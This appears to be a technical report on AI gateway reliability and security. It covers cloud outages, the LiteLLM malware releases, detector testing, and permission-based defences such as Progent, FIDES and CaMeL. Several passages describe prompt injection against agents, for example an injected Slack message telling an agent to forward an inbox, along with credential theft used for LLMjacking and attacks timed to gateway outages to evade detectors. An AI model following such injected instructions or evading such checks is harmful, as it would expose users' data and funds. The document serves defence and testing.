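1. On 29 May, Google added new checks to Service Control, the service that decides whether a call is within the customer's quota. It released the code region by region. But the code would run only after a particular kind of policy change, so the gradual release never tested it.
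2. On 12 June, at about 10:45 Pacific time, a policy change with unintended blank fields entered the database.
3. The database copied the change to every region within seconds.
4. The new code could not handle the blank fields, so Service Control crashed, restarted and crashed again all over the world.

Google had built in a switch to turn the new checks off, but the checks had no error handling and no feature flag that would have let Google activate them one region at a time.

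Accounts differ on how long the failure lasted. ilert's *Postmortem Library* reports about three hours, with most regions stable within two. One large American region took longer because customers' programs kept retrying their failed calls and overloaded it. Pingoru's *Google Cloud incident* (2025), which follows the official status page, reports 7 hours and 27 minutes before Google marked the incident as resolved. According to BTW Media, the failure did not directly affect streaming connections and infrastructure that were already running, because these did not need a new decision from Service Control.

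In both cases, the data the checks relied on reached every machine at once, and the code could not handle it. An AI gateway depends on similar data, such as pattern lists, thresholds and the prompts for LLM judges. An operator might test a new version of the gateway for a week but later send a new pattern list to every copy within a minute.

A gateway could instead keep using the last valid version of its configuration when a new one is unreadable. This avoids the choice between failing open and failing closed, at least for a while. But recent changes don't take effect, so the gateway might still accept an employee whose access the operator has just withdrawn.

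### Configurations that are wrong but valid

Both outages produced errors that customers noticed immediately. A gateway can also load a wrong configuration without any error. Suppose a detector scores requests from 0 to 1 and the operator means to block anything above 0.5. If someone types 0.05, the gateway blocks many harmless requests and users complain. If someone types 0.95, the gateway lets most harmful requests through, and the only visible change is fewer complaints. A format check would reject a threshold of 5 but accept 0.95.

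A staged rollout limits the damage from errors that people notice. Suppose an operator runs 100 copies of the gateway and sends each new configuration to one copy for half an hour before the others receive it. If the configuration crashes the gateway, the operator loses at most 1% of the service for 30 minutes, which equals an 18-second outage of the whole service. A faulty file that reaches every copy at once could cause a three-hour outage, as happened at Cloudflare.

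But the threshold of 0.95 would pass this trial, because the first copy answers every request and reports no errors. To catch the mistake, the operator would have to send that copy some harmful test requests and check that it still blocks them. Staging also delays urgent changes. A new pattern against an ongoing attack would protect only one copy in a hundred for the first half hour. Operators who need a faster route for emergencies should at least try the change on one copy for a minute, since people make more mistakes when they hurry.

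### The malicious LiteLLM releases

Anyone can install LiteLLM, one of the gateways described earlier, from a public registry. In 2026, attackers twice published a version that contained malware. The table compares the two incidents.

| | March | October |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious versions | 1.82.7 and 1.82.8 | 1.107.0 |
| On PyPI, the registry for Python packages | About 40 minutes from 10:39 UTC on 24 March | 11:39 to 13:23 UTC on 21 October |
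| Official Docker images (ready-to-run copies) | Not affected | Affected from 11:46 to 14:20 UTC |
| Downloads from PyPI | More than 119,000 | About 49,000 |
| How the attackers got in | Through a compromised security scanner | With a key exposed in May |

The March times come from LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), but Sonatype's *Compromised litellm PyPI Package Delivers Multi-Stage Credential Stealer* (2026) puts the exposure at two hours or more. LiteLLM tells everyone who installed or upgraded the package before 16:00 UTC that day to check their systems, which is the safer window to use.

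*Security Townhall Updates* (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026), by LiteLLM's chief executive and chief technology officer, explains how the attackers got in. They had compromised Trivy, a security scanner that LiteLLM's build system used. The build system was not set to use a known version of Trivy, so it ran the compromised one. All steps of the build shared one environment, which held long-lived passwords for publishing new versions of LiteLLM, so the scanner could read these passwords even though it needed none of them.

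The malware collected cloud credentials, database passwords and whatever else it found in the machine's settings. OSV's security advisory, *GHSA-5mg7-485q-xm76* (2026), rates the incident as critical and advises anyone who ran the package to assume that every credential within its reach may have leaked. PyPI's download count (2026) overstates the number of victims because automated systems download the same package many times. The scale became clearer in August, when *LiteLLM Supply-Chain Attack Exposed Credentials Across 2,500 Organizations* (Ofonagoro, 2026) reported that more than 2,500 organisations may have lost credentials.

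Operators could not rely on the project's own page for a warning. After a public warning appeared on GitHub, where LiteLLM's developers keep their code, the owner's account closed it as "not planned" and hundreds of bots flooded the discussion (FutureSearch, *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)*, 2026). FutureSearch, the company that first reported the malware to PyPI, suspected that the attackers controlled the account.

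LiteLLM paused its releases until 30 March and changed how it makes them. It separated testing, scanning and publishing, began replacing long-lived passwords with short-lived ones, and started signing its Docker images so users could verify where they came from.

### Why the new safeguards did not stop the second attack

*The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Wang, 2026) gives the company's final account of the October incident. On 27 May, someone at LiteLLM published a configuration file that contained the master key to an internal tool for running AI agents. The team removed the file and listed the exposed keys for revocation, but nobody revoked the master key. An attacker used it to enter the tool 136 days later, on 10 October.

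The tool held a GitHub token that belonged to the owner of LiteLLM's account and gave full access to all its code. From there the attacker obtained the tokens of two more engineers. Restrictions on the release system blocked a first attempt to change it, so the attacker used the owner's token to switch them off. A release also normally needed approval from a special account tied to one device in LiteLLM's office, but the company had relaxed this rule earlier that week to publish fixes faster. Any two engineers could now release a version, so the two engineers' stolen tokens were enough to meet the requirement.

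Wang adds that the owner's token would have been enough to remove the approval rule anyway. That seems the more important point. LiteLLM had added several safeguards since March, but one account could turn them all off, which made it a single point of failure. A tool described as experimental held that account's token.

Signing did not help either, because the attacker used LiteLLM's real release process to build and sign the malicious version. A signature proves only which process published a file, so users could not tell from it that the process had used the wrong code. Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026) reports that the build records listed a source whose address differed from the real one by a hyphen, so a user who checked the source as well as the signature could have spotted the fraud.

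LiteLLM learned of the release after about 80 minutes. Removing the Docker images took another 80, partly because the company had to wake the people with access to that registry. It then removed all but one member from its GitHub organisation and began revoking all its tokens, assuming the attacker had copied every one.

Operators who waited before installing new versions avoided both attacks. ITmedia's *Pythonを起動するだけで認証情報が盗まれる LiteLLMに混入した悪性コードの正体* (2026) describes a security service from the Japanese company GMO Flatt Security that holds back new Python packages for three days. The company says none of its customers were harmed in October. The delay also holds back security fixes, so operators need a way to let those through sooner. Pinning, or fixing the version number to install, helps too. In March, it kept the official Docker image from pulling in the new packages. In October, the malicious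 image was labeled "latest", so anyone whose system fetched that label during those two and a half hours received it.

### Why stored provider keys raise the stakes

A gateway needs a credential for every model provider it calls, so one break-in can expose all of them. The October malware included a function to search LiteLLM's database for provider keys. Help Net Security cautions that this shows what the attackers wanted but does not prove they succeeded against any particular gateway. On 26 October, Martin (2026) reported in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* that no organisation had publicly confirmed a breach.

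Within about four and a half hours, the attackers were testing stolen credentials for Amazon's cloud to see which AI models they could reach. Security researchers at Wiz call this pattern "LLMjacking", in which criminals run AI models on someone else's account and leave the victim with the bill. A stolen provider key also works without the gateway, so the thief's requests bypass its detectors and do not appear in its logs. This can continue after the gateway is repaired, until someone replaces the keys at every provider, and in October they had less than a working day to do it.

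Even so, storing keys centrally can be safer on average. Suppose 20 applications each hold one key, and each has a 2% chance of a break-in per year. The organisation then loses an average of 0.4 keys a year and, if the break-ins are independent, will practically never lose all 20 at once. If a gateway with a 1% chance of a break-in per year holds all the keys instead, the average loss falls to 0.2 keys a year, but there is a 1% chance each year of losing all 20. Break-ins at the separate applications may not be independent, however, since a malicious release of a library they all use would also expose every key at once.

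Moving the keys to a separate secrets store helps if someone steals the gateway's database or, as in May, finds its configuration file. It helps much less against malware inside the gateway, because the gateway must fetch the keys and the malware can do the same. Short-lived credentials limit how long a stolen copy is useful. An operator can also give each key a spending limit and only the permissions it needs, which LiteLLM had not done with its owner's token.

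The operator could also split the gateway, for example into one for customer service and another for agents that manage the company's servers. An intruder who broke into one would then get only some of the keys. But each gateway needs its own updates and settings, and their policies can become inconsistent, which removes one of the reasons for having a gateway.

Logs can also contain credentials. According to Help Net Security, LiteLLM found that the coding agent Claude Code sometimes includes a user's GitHub token in a reply, so a gateway that records full replies may be storing tokens unintentionally. LiteLLM at first suspected that the attacker had found its tokens in logged replies. Wang later said the attacker got them through the exposed master key, but other operators who log full replies still risk storing users' tokens.

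Someone who controls a gateway could also tamper with the verdicts. The October malware included a component that regularly checked a file on GitHub for the address of further code to run. The file was empty when researchers looked on 21 October, and the activity they observed was credential theft. But the same access would have let an intruder make the gateway return "allow" for chosen requests while every detector kept working.

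### Replicas and what they share

The usual protection against an outage is to run several copies, or replicas, of the gateway. How much this helps depends on what the replicas share. For two replicas, the beta factor formula used earlier for detectors applies. The fraction of time a gateway is down replaces the miss rate, and β is the fraction of its failures with causes that affect both replicas.

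A gateway that works 99.9% of the time is down for about 43 minutes in a 30-day month. The table shows how long both replicas would be down together.

| Share of failures with a common cause (β) | Both replicas down, per month |
|---|---|
| 0% | 2.6 seconds |
| 10% | 4.4 minutes |
| 50% | 22 minutes |
| 100% | 43 minutes |

Even if only a tenth of failures have a cause that takes down both replicas, those failures account for nearly all of the remaining downtime. A third replica would then reduce downtime by only about two seconds a month, and the operator would gain more by looking for causes of failure that the first two share.

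Replicas in one region share its power, network and local services. Placing them in two regions removes that dependency, but requires more hosting and sometimes slows answers. A second region would not have helped against Google's faulty policy, which reached every region within seconds. Replicas that all install a new release on the same day would also all have received the LiteLLM malware. Adding replicas improves availability, but each one is another machine an intruder can attack, and breaking into one is enough to copy the keys.

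Replicas also need spare capacity. If two of them each run at 70% of capacity and one fails, the other receives 140% of what it can handle and may fail as well. To avoid this, each must normally run at no more than 50%, or 67% if there are three. Retries add more load, as they did in Google's slowest region, so the safe limit is lower.

Another shared dependency arises when the gateway's provider also hosts its detectors. An outage at that provider stops both, so nothing harmful gets through while the gateway is down. But if the operator switches to a backup gateway elsewhere that relies on the same detectors, the backup can reach the models but gets no verdicts, so it has to block everything or forward everything unchecked. A backup gateway therefore needs at least one detector that works without the main provider. The easiest to arrange is a rule layer that runs inside the gateway.

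### A second path to the models

Some failures stop every replica, so an operator may want a second path that shares as little as possible with the first. The safest version is a gateway from another vendor with its own detectors, settings and provider keys. It also takes the most work, because the operator has to maintain two policies and keep their verdicts similar. If the backup sits idle, its first test may come during an outage. Google's faulty code had similarly been in place for two weeks without anyone knowing it was broken, because it had never run. Sending a small share of ordinary traffic through the backup every day would reveal most such faults.

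The cheapest version lets applications call the model providers directly while the gateway is down. This restores service in minutes, without any detectors. How much harm gets through depends mainly on how long the direct path stays open. Suppose the gateway's detectors jointly miss 5% of harmful requests, and all traffic takes the direct path during one three-hour outage in a 720-hour month. The share of harmful requests that get through over the month is

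$$\frac{717}{720} \times 5\% + \frac{3}{720} \times 100\% \approx 5.4\%$$

That increase is small, but it would be larger if the developers of one application with 5% of the traffic forgot to switch back after the outage. Over the following month, 5% of harmful requests would go unchecked, and the share that gets through would rise to 9.75%, as in the earlier example of incomplete coverage.

A forgotten workaround therefore lets through far more than the emergency did. Krebs on Security (2025) lists questions for companies affected by the Cloudflare outage, including who approved the emergency changes, whether staff moved their work to unapproved services, and whether the workarounds have become permanent. These questions can come up often. ThousandEyes notes that Cloudflare had another outage on 5 December, 17 days after the first.

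The calculation assumes that harmful requests arrive at a steady rate. Someone who can bring the gateway down, or who notices that it is down, could send all their requests during those three hours, when no detector would check them. A direct path that opens automatically when the gateway fails would make this easier, because an attacker who could not get past the detectors might still be able to overload the gateway.

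Having no second path also has risks. If employees lose their tools for six hours, some will turn to personal accounts, where the company has neither detectors nor logs. A limited path the operator has planned is probably better than one employees improvise. It could be open only to low-risk applications, run at least a rule layer, use keys that work only during an emergency, and close automatically after a few hours. An agent that can delete files or make payments should wait until the gateway is back.

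## How can an operator find and reduce these weaknesses?

Suppose a retailer runs one gateway for two applications, a customer chatbot and an agent that reads customers' emails and issues refunds. The gateway applies the any-flag rule to a rule layer, a trained classifier and two LLM judges, A and B. The retailer and its test results are invented, but an operator could run the same tests on any gateway of this kind.

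### Listing what each part depends on

The operator starts with a list, because a shared dependency has no visible effect while everything works.

| Part | Where it runs | What it needs | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule layer | Inside the gateway | Pattern file | Security team |
| Classifier | Company server | Fixed model file | Security team |
| Judge A | Provider X | Large model, prompt, API key | Provider X, security team |
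| Judge B | Provider X | Small model, prompt, API key | Provider X, security team |
| Gateway | Two replicas in one region | Configuration file, key store | Platform team |

Both judges stop if Provider X has an outage or the API key expires. All four detectors also need the gateway to extract the right text from each request. The operator should later switch off parts that share a dependency, both one at a time and together.

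### Scoring every detector on the same items

The operator collects 300 harmful and 1,000 harmless items, including emails and proposed refunds, and asks people to label them. The operator then runs every detector on every item. In production, the gateway may cancel the remaining checks after the first block, so the operator has to turn this feature off for the test.

The test should call the judges the way the gateway does. Yang first gave judges ten actions per call. When Yang repeated a sample with one action per call, about one in ten verdicts changed.

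Once the operator has all the verdicts, they can calculate the effect of removing a detector just by recounting. For example, the joint misses without the rule layer are the harmful items that the other three detectors all missed.

| Detector | Harmful items it misses alone, of 300 | Joint misses if removed | Harmless items it flags, of 1,000 | False blocks if removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule layer | 75 | 9 | 4 | 47 |
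| Classifier | 60 | 2 | 30 | 26 |
| Judge A | 30 | 1 | 12 | 45 |
| Judge B | 33 | 0 | 15 | 42 |
| None removed | | 0 | | 50 |

The rule layer has the worst miss rate of the four detectors, but removing it weakens the gateway most. The same pattern appears in Yang's data. If a referral to a human counts as a miss, the rule layer and four judges all missed the same 2 of 560 harmful actions, and without the rule layer, the judges all missed the same 19. If a referral counts as a catch, removing the rule layer raises the number of shared misses only from 2 to 5.

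An outage at Provider X removes both judges, leaving only the rule layer and classifier, which jointly miss 24 of the 300 items (8%). Removing one detector at a time would not reveal this, because removing judge A adds only one joint miss and removing judge B adds none. Judge B looks unnecessary in that test, but the operator might gain more from moving it to another provider than from deleting it.

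Removing the classifier would cut false blocks from 50 to 26 and add two joint misses. On the earlier mix of a million requests, the gateway would block about 24,000 fewer harmless requests and let through about 7 more harmful ones. The second figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 1 to 24, because it is based on only two misses in 300. The classifier also matters more when the judges are down, since the rule layer alone misses a quarter of the harmful items.

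### Testing the assembled stack

The recount assumes that the detectors don't affect each other. The operator can check this by sending all 1,300 items through the complete gateway in its normal order. If the gateway blocks anything other than the expected 300 harmful and 50 harmless items, the cause may be a step that rewrites text, a verdict that the gateway misreads or a judge whose output changed between runs. Alotaibi and Ahmed advise treating such estimates as a best case. Their assembled stack did worse on both attacks and harmless prompts than its components' separate results implied.

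They also suggest two inexpensive runs without safeguards before the main test, one with attacks and one with harmless prompts. If the unprotected model already refuses nearly everything, the main test can't show what the safeguards add.

Some differences between runs come from chance. Alotaibi and Ahmed's automated grader gave a different harmful-or-not label on 4.7% of repeated calls with an identical prompt, so they took the majority of five judgments. On Llama 2, their first two runs seemed to confirm one of their main findings, but that support disappeared after a third run. An operator who runs a test only once can't tell a real change from chance variation.

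### What a result of zero joint misses allows

If the true joint miss rate is $p$, the chance of finding no joint misses in $n$ independent items is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

With 300 items, the bound is about 1%, so the retailer's perfect result is compatible with 10 of every 1,000 harmful requests getting through. A single joint miss would have raised the bound to about 1.6%. To show that the rate is below 0.1%, the operator would need to test about 3,000 harmful items without a joint miss.

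In Yang's first collection, the rule layer never missed the same harmful action as any of the judges. But the collection has only 129 harmful actions, so the true rate of shared misses could be as high as 2.3%. Yang concludes that this collection cannot distinguish one stack from another.

Similar items weaken the evidence further. If someone wrote the 300 items by varying 30 basic examples, and the detectors treat all variants of an example alike, the test has only 30 independent items and the bound is 9.5%.

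The formula also holds only if future harmful requests resemble the test items, which an adaptive attacker can prevent. Alotaibi and Ahmed's likelihood filter blocked all 100 harmful prompts that carried one known attack string. The formula would put its miss rate below 3%, but the filter blocked none of the fluent prompts that an automated search generated for the same 100 requests. Even without such a search, someone who makes 100 independent attempts against a stack with a 1% joint miss rate has a 63% chance of at least one success, and can then reuse whatever worked.

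The operator therefore also needs people or programs to attack the assembled stack, and should record how much effort the attacks took. Alotaibi and Ahmed report 0 successes in 300 attempts on Llama 2. They state explicitly that this means they found no attack within the search budget, not that they measured a success rate of zero.

### Why test results expire

A provider can change the model behind a judge even when nothing changes on the gateway. Yang requested Claude Opus 5 for 112 batches of actions, but the provider served the older Opus 4.8 for 50 of them. In 12 of these, the switch followed a refusal. Two others showed a sequence of versions, and the remaining 36 could be detected only from the field naming the model that answered.

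The rate of switching also varied between collections. Opus 4.8 judged 79% of the harmful actions in Yang's third collection, but only 32% of those in the first. Yang draws no conclusion about the reason, but an operator still can't assume that a substitute model receives a random sample of the traffic.

The model version can matter a lot. Claude Sonnet 4.6 missed 21 of the 560 harmful actions in one run, and the newer Sonnet 5 missed 95 in another. Yang attributes most of the difference to the version, although the two runs also delivered the tasks differently. But Sonnet 5 raised fewer false alarms, 4 compared with 76.

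Suppose the retailer tested a version of judge A that misses 4% of harmful items, and Provider X now sends half of all calls to a version that misses 17%. If the calls are split at random, the judge's miss rate rises to 10.5%. If 79% of the harmful requests go to the weaker version, it rises to 14.3%. The gateway's settings are the same in all three situations, so the operator can tell them apart only by logging the served version with each verdict.

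The model that answers a call can differ from the one named in the settings, so it helps to log which model answered. Yang requested "deepseek-chat", and a model called "deepseek-v4-flash" answered all 1,638 calls. Requesting a fixed version helps where the provider offers one. When Yang did this for three Claude models, every call got the version requested. A useful log entry also includes the time, the raw reply and a fingerprint of the prompt, so that the operator can check later whether the prompt changed.

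A version log can't explain every change. On the same 379 harmless actions, the judge recorded as Sonnet 4.6 raised 76 false alarms in the later run, up from 6. It also missed fewer harmful actions, 21 instead of 38, as if it had been made stricter. A judge recorded as Opus 4.8 got worse in both respects, with misses rising from 48 to 72 and false alarms from 4 to 18. The model versions may have changed between runs, but Yang also collected the verdicts differently in the later run.

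The retailer should therefore repeat the full test after any change of model, prompt, rules or text extraction, and run a small test every day. For example, it could draw 50 harmless items at random from a labelled pool and investigate if a judge flags four or more. With a false-block rate of 1.6%, this would cause a needless investigation on about 1% of days. If the rate jumped to 20%, the test would have a more than 99% chance of detecting it on the first day. On any one day, the test would usually miss a rise from 1.6% to 3%.

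### Breaking each part on purpose

A fault test shows what the gateway does when a verdict is late, missing or wrong. The operator runs it on a separate copy of the gateway, with test keys and a refund tool that moves no money.

| Fault | How to cause it | What to look for |
|---|---|---|
| Delay | Hold the detector's answer until after the deadline | Requests that pass unchecked, or a growing queue |
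| Crash | Stop the detector's process | Whether the gateway follows the chosen error policy |
| Overload | Return code 429 to every call | Retries that add to the load |
| Unusable reply | Return an empty text, a refusal or half a verdict | A log entry that says "allow" |
| Wrong verdict | Answer "allow" to everything | How long it takes for anyone to notice |

For each fault, the operator sends two requests, one harmless and one harmful in a way that only the broken detector would normally catch. The gateway fails open if it passes both and fails closed if it blocks both. If another detector also catches the harmful request, a gateway that fails open will still block it and appear to work correctly.

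The operator can take these requests from the earlier scores. The rule layer alone catches nine harmful items, the classifier alone catches two, and judge A alone catches one. No item depends on judge B, so to test it the operator has to set the other detectors to log only. Testing five faults on each of four detectors, with two requests in each of two applications, takes 80 requests. One unchecked request is enough to prove that a gap exists, whereas measuring a miss rate takes hundreds of items.

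Real failures are a good source of unusable replies. In two of Yang's test calls, the judge copied an identifier from the example in its instructions instead of naming the action it was judging, and did so again when retried. In another test, a platform filter blocked every reply from the Haiku judge for 40 of 598 risky shell commands. A gateway that failed open on that judge would have gone without the judge's verdict on those 40 risky commands.

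The operator then tests shared parts. Cutting the connection to Provider X removes both judges. Loading a valid but wrong threshold shows whether a staged rollout would catch it. Stopping one replica under heavy traffic shows whether the other can carry the load. Finally, the operator stops both replicas and tries to reach the model provider from each application's own machine. If an application's machine can connect, that application can bypass the gateway at any time.

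### Limits that don't depend on a verdict

An operator can also restrict what an agent can do, so that an attack does less harm if every detector misses it. Suppose the retailer's refund system accepts at most 20 refunds a day from the agent, each up to €50 and only to the card used for the purchase. Fraudulent emails can then cost the retailer at most €1,000 a day in refunds. Unlike the 1% bound from the test, this limit holds against an adaptive attacker, as long as the agent has no other way to move money or change the limit.

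Fixed limits like these suit an agent with one job. A general assistant needs different tools for each task, so Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, let a language model write the permissions. In their example, a user asks an agent to carry out the tasks in an email from Alice:

1. The first policy allows the agent only to search for that email.
2. The email asks for a summary of recent messages on Slack, a workplace chat service. The model proposes allowing the tools for this. A separate program compares the old and new policies by formal logic and finds that the new one allows more, so it needs approval.
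3. The agent looks up the user's Slack name, and the policy now allows messages only to that name. This narrows the permissions, so it takes effect automatically.
4. One of the recent messages contains an injected instruction to forward the inbox to a stranger. No rule allows the agent to send email, so Progent blocks the call.

Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo, a benchmark of office, travel, banking and messaging tasks in which some of the material agents read contains injected instructions. Attack success fell from 39.9% to 1.0%, even with every request for more permissions approved automatically. It fell to 0% when a person reviewed the first policy and each expansion of permissions. Only 6% of policy updates were expansions, so the reviewer would have had fairly little to do.

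Tests of Progent by others are mostly favourable. In *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026), Progent reduced average attack success from 25.8% to 4.2%, and an attack adapted to it succeeded only 2.6% of the time. The adapted attack used a single handwritten template, so this is weak evidence that Progent would stop a determined attacker. *INFUSE* (2026) adapted Progent to agents that write free-form shell commands, and there it did much worse. On three of the four models with usable data, the agents completed 64% to 75% less of their work. This result applies only to that adaptation, but it suggests that permissions are easier to write for structured tool calls.

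### Tracking where data came from

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a Microsoft design that lets an agent read untrusted material but restricts what it can do afterwards. FIDES labels data by whether it is trusted and who may read it. It gives the main model a placeholder instead of untrusted text. A second model, which has no tools, can read the hidden text and answer a narrow question, such as whether an email asks for a meeting. If the main model reads untrusted text itself, fixed rules stop it from taking consequential actions.

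On AgentDojo, 152 injections succeeded against an ordinary agent, by the researchers' own count after they removed misjudged cases. None succeeded against FIDES with its rules turned on. The same rules also stopped every attack on the ordinary agent, so the main benefit of the placeholders is letting the agent complete more tasks safely. The table shows the share of tasks completed with GPT-4o when there was no attack.

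| Agent | Office | Travel | Banking | Messaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, no rules | 75% | 70% | 99% | 93% |
| Ordinary, with rules | 37% | 73% | 38% | 20% |
| FIDES, with rules | 59% | 41% | 53% | 48% |

Many of the banking tasks that the agent could no longer complete ask it to read a file and follow its instructions, which the rules forbid. The loss was smaller with a stronger model. With OpenAI's o1, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks.

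The perfect security result depends on the labels. Costa and colleagues marked a data field as untrusted if at least one attack in the benchmark used it. A real operator doesn't know which fields an attacker will use, and one field wrongly marked as trusted could let an injection through.

CaMeL, from 2025, separates the two roles more strictly. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) describes one model that plans the task without ever receiving a tool's output, and another that reads the output but makes no decisions. The plan is a program in a restricted form of Python, according to *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025), and CaMeL checks the origin of the data before each tool call. For the retailer, it could require a refund's amount and recipient to come from the order database, never from an email.

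In recent tests, CaMeL stopped nearly all attacks, but agents using it completed few tasks. In *Beyond Instruction Override* (2026), between 1% and 2% of attacks succeeded, and agents completed 13.3% of tasks when not under attack. The researchers wrote the CaMeL policies themselves, so better policies might improve these results. *The Devil is in the Context* (2026) reports that 2.5% of attacks succeeded with CaMeL, compared with 17.5% without a defence, but agents using CaMeL completed only 27.5% of tasks. With PromptArmor, another defence in that test, 7.5% of attacks succeeded and agents completed 90% of tasks. The percentages are consistent with a test of 40 cases, in which CaMeL would have stopped two more attacks than PromptArmor.

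These designs also use more computing. *CapLite* (2026), which promotes a competing method, measured an average of 28,000 tokens per task without a defence, 63,400 with Progent and 93,700 with CaMeL. CaMeL let through 20 of 13,935 attacks, and Progent let through 676. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) reports model costs for 17 desktop tasks of $5.40 with CaMeL and $76.07 with FIDES.

### What permissions leave open, and how to test them

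A permitted action can still be harmful. *NOMOS* (2026) turned written company policies into fixed checks on tool calls and stopped almost every attack that AgentDojo counts. But injected instructions still diverted payments to payees the user already knew, and in nine cases the agent deleted something because an attacker told it to. These systems also don't reliably protect the text an agent writes. In an example from Costa and colleagues, an email makes the second model return an empty summary. Tool permissions do little for a chatbot that only talks, so the retailer still needs its detectors.

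Progent is the easiest of the three to add to a gateway. It can run as a proxy between an agent and its tools, but then it doesn't cover tools built into the agent. CaMeL and FIDES change how the agent works, so the retailer's developers would have to rebuild the refund agent.

Permissions need their own tests, because a model that resists injection can make a weak permission layer look good. In *aiAuthZ* (2026), no attacks succeeded in 20 banking cases when a gateway had a list of approved payees, but none succeeded against the same models without the gateway either. *Bounded Agents* (2026) avoids this problem by inserting the attacker's tool call directly after the agent's first legitimate one, as if the attacker fully controlled the model. The retailer could insert a forbidden refund in the same way and check whether it goes through. In the *Bounded Agents* test, four of the successful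 attacks worked because the policy had no rule for that combination of tools. The operator can fix this by adding the rule.
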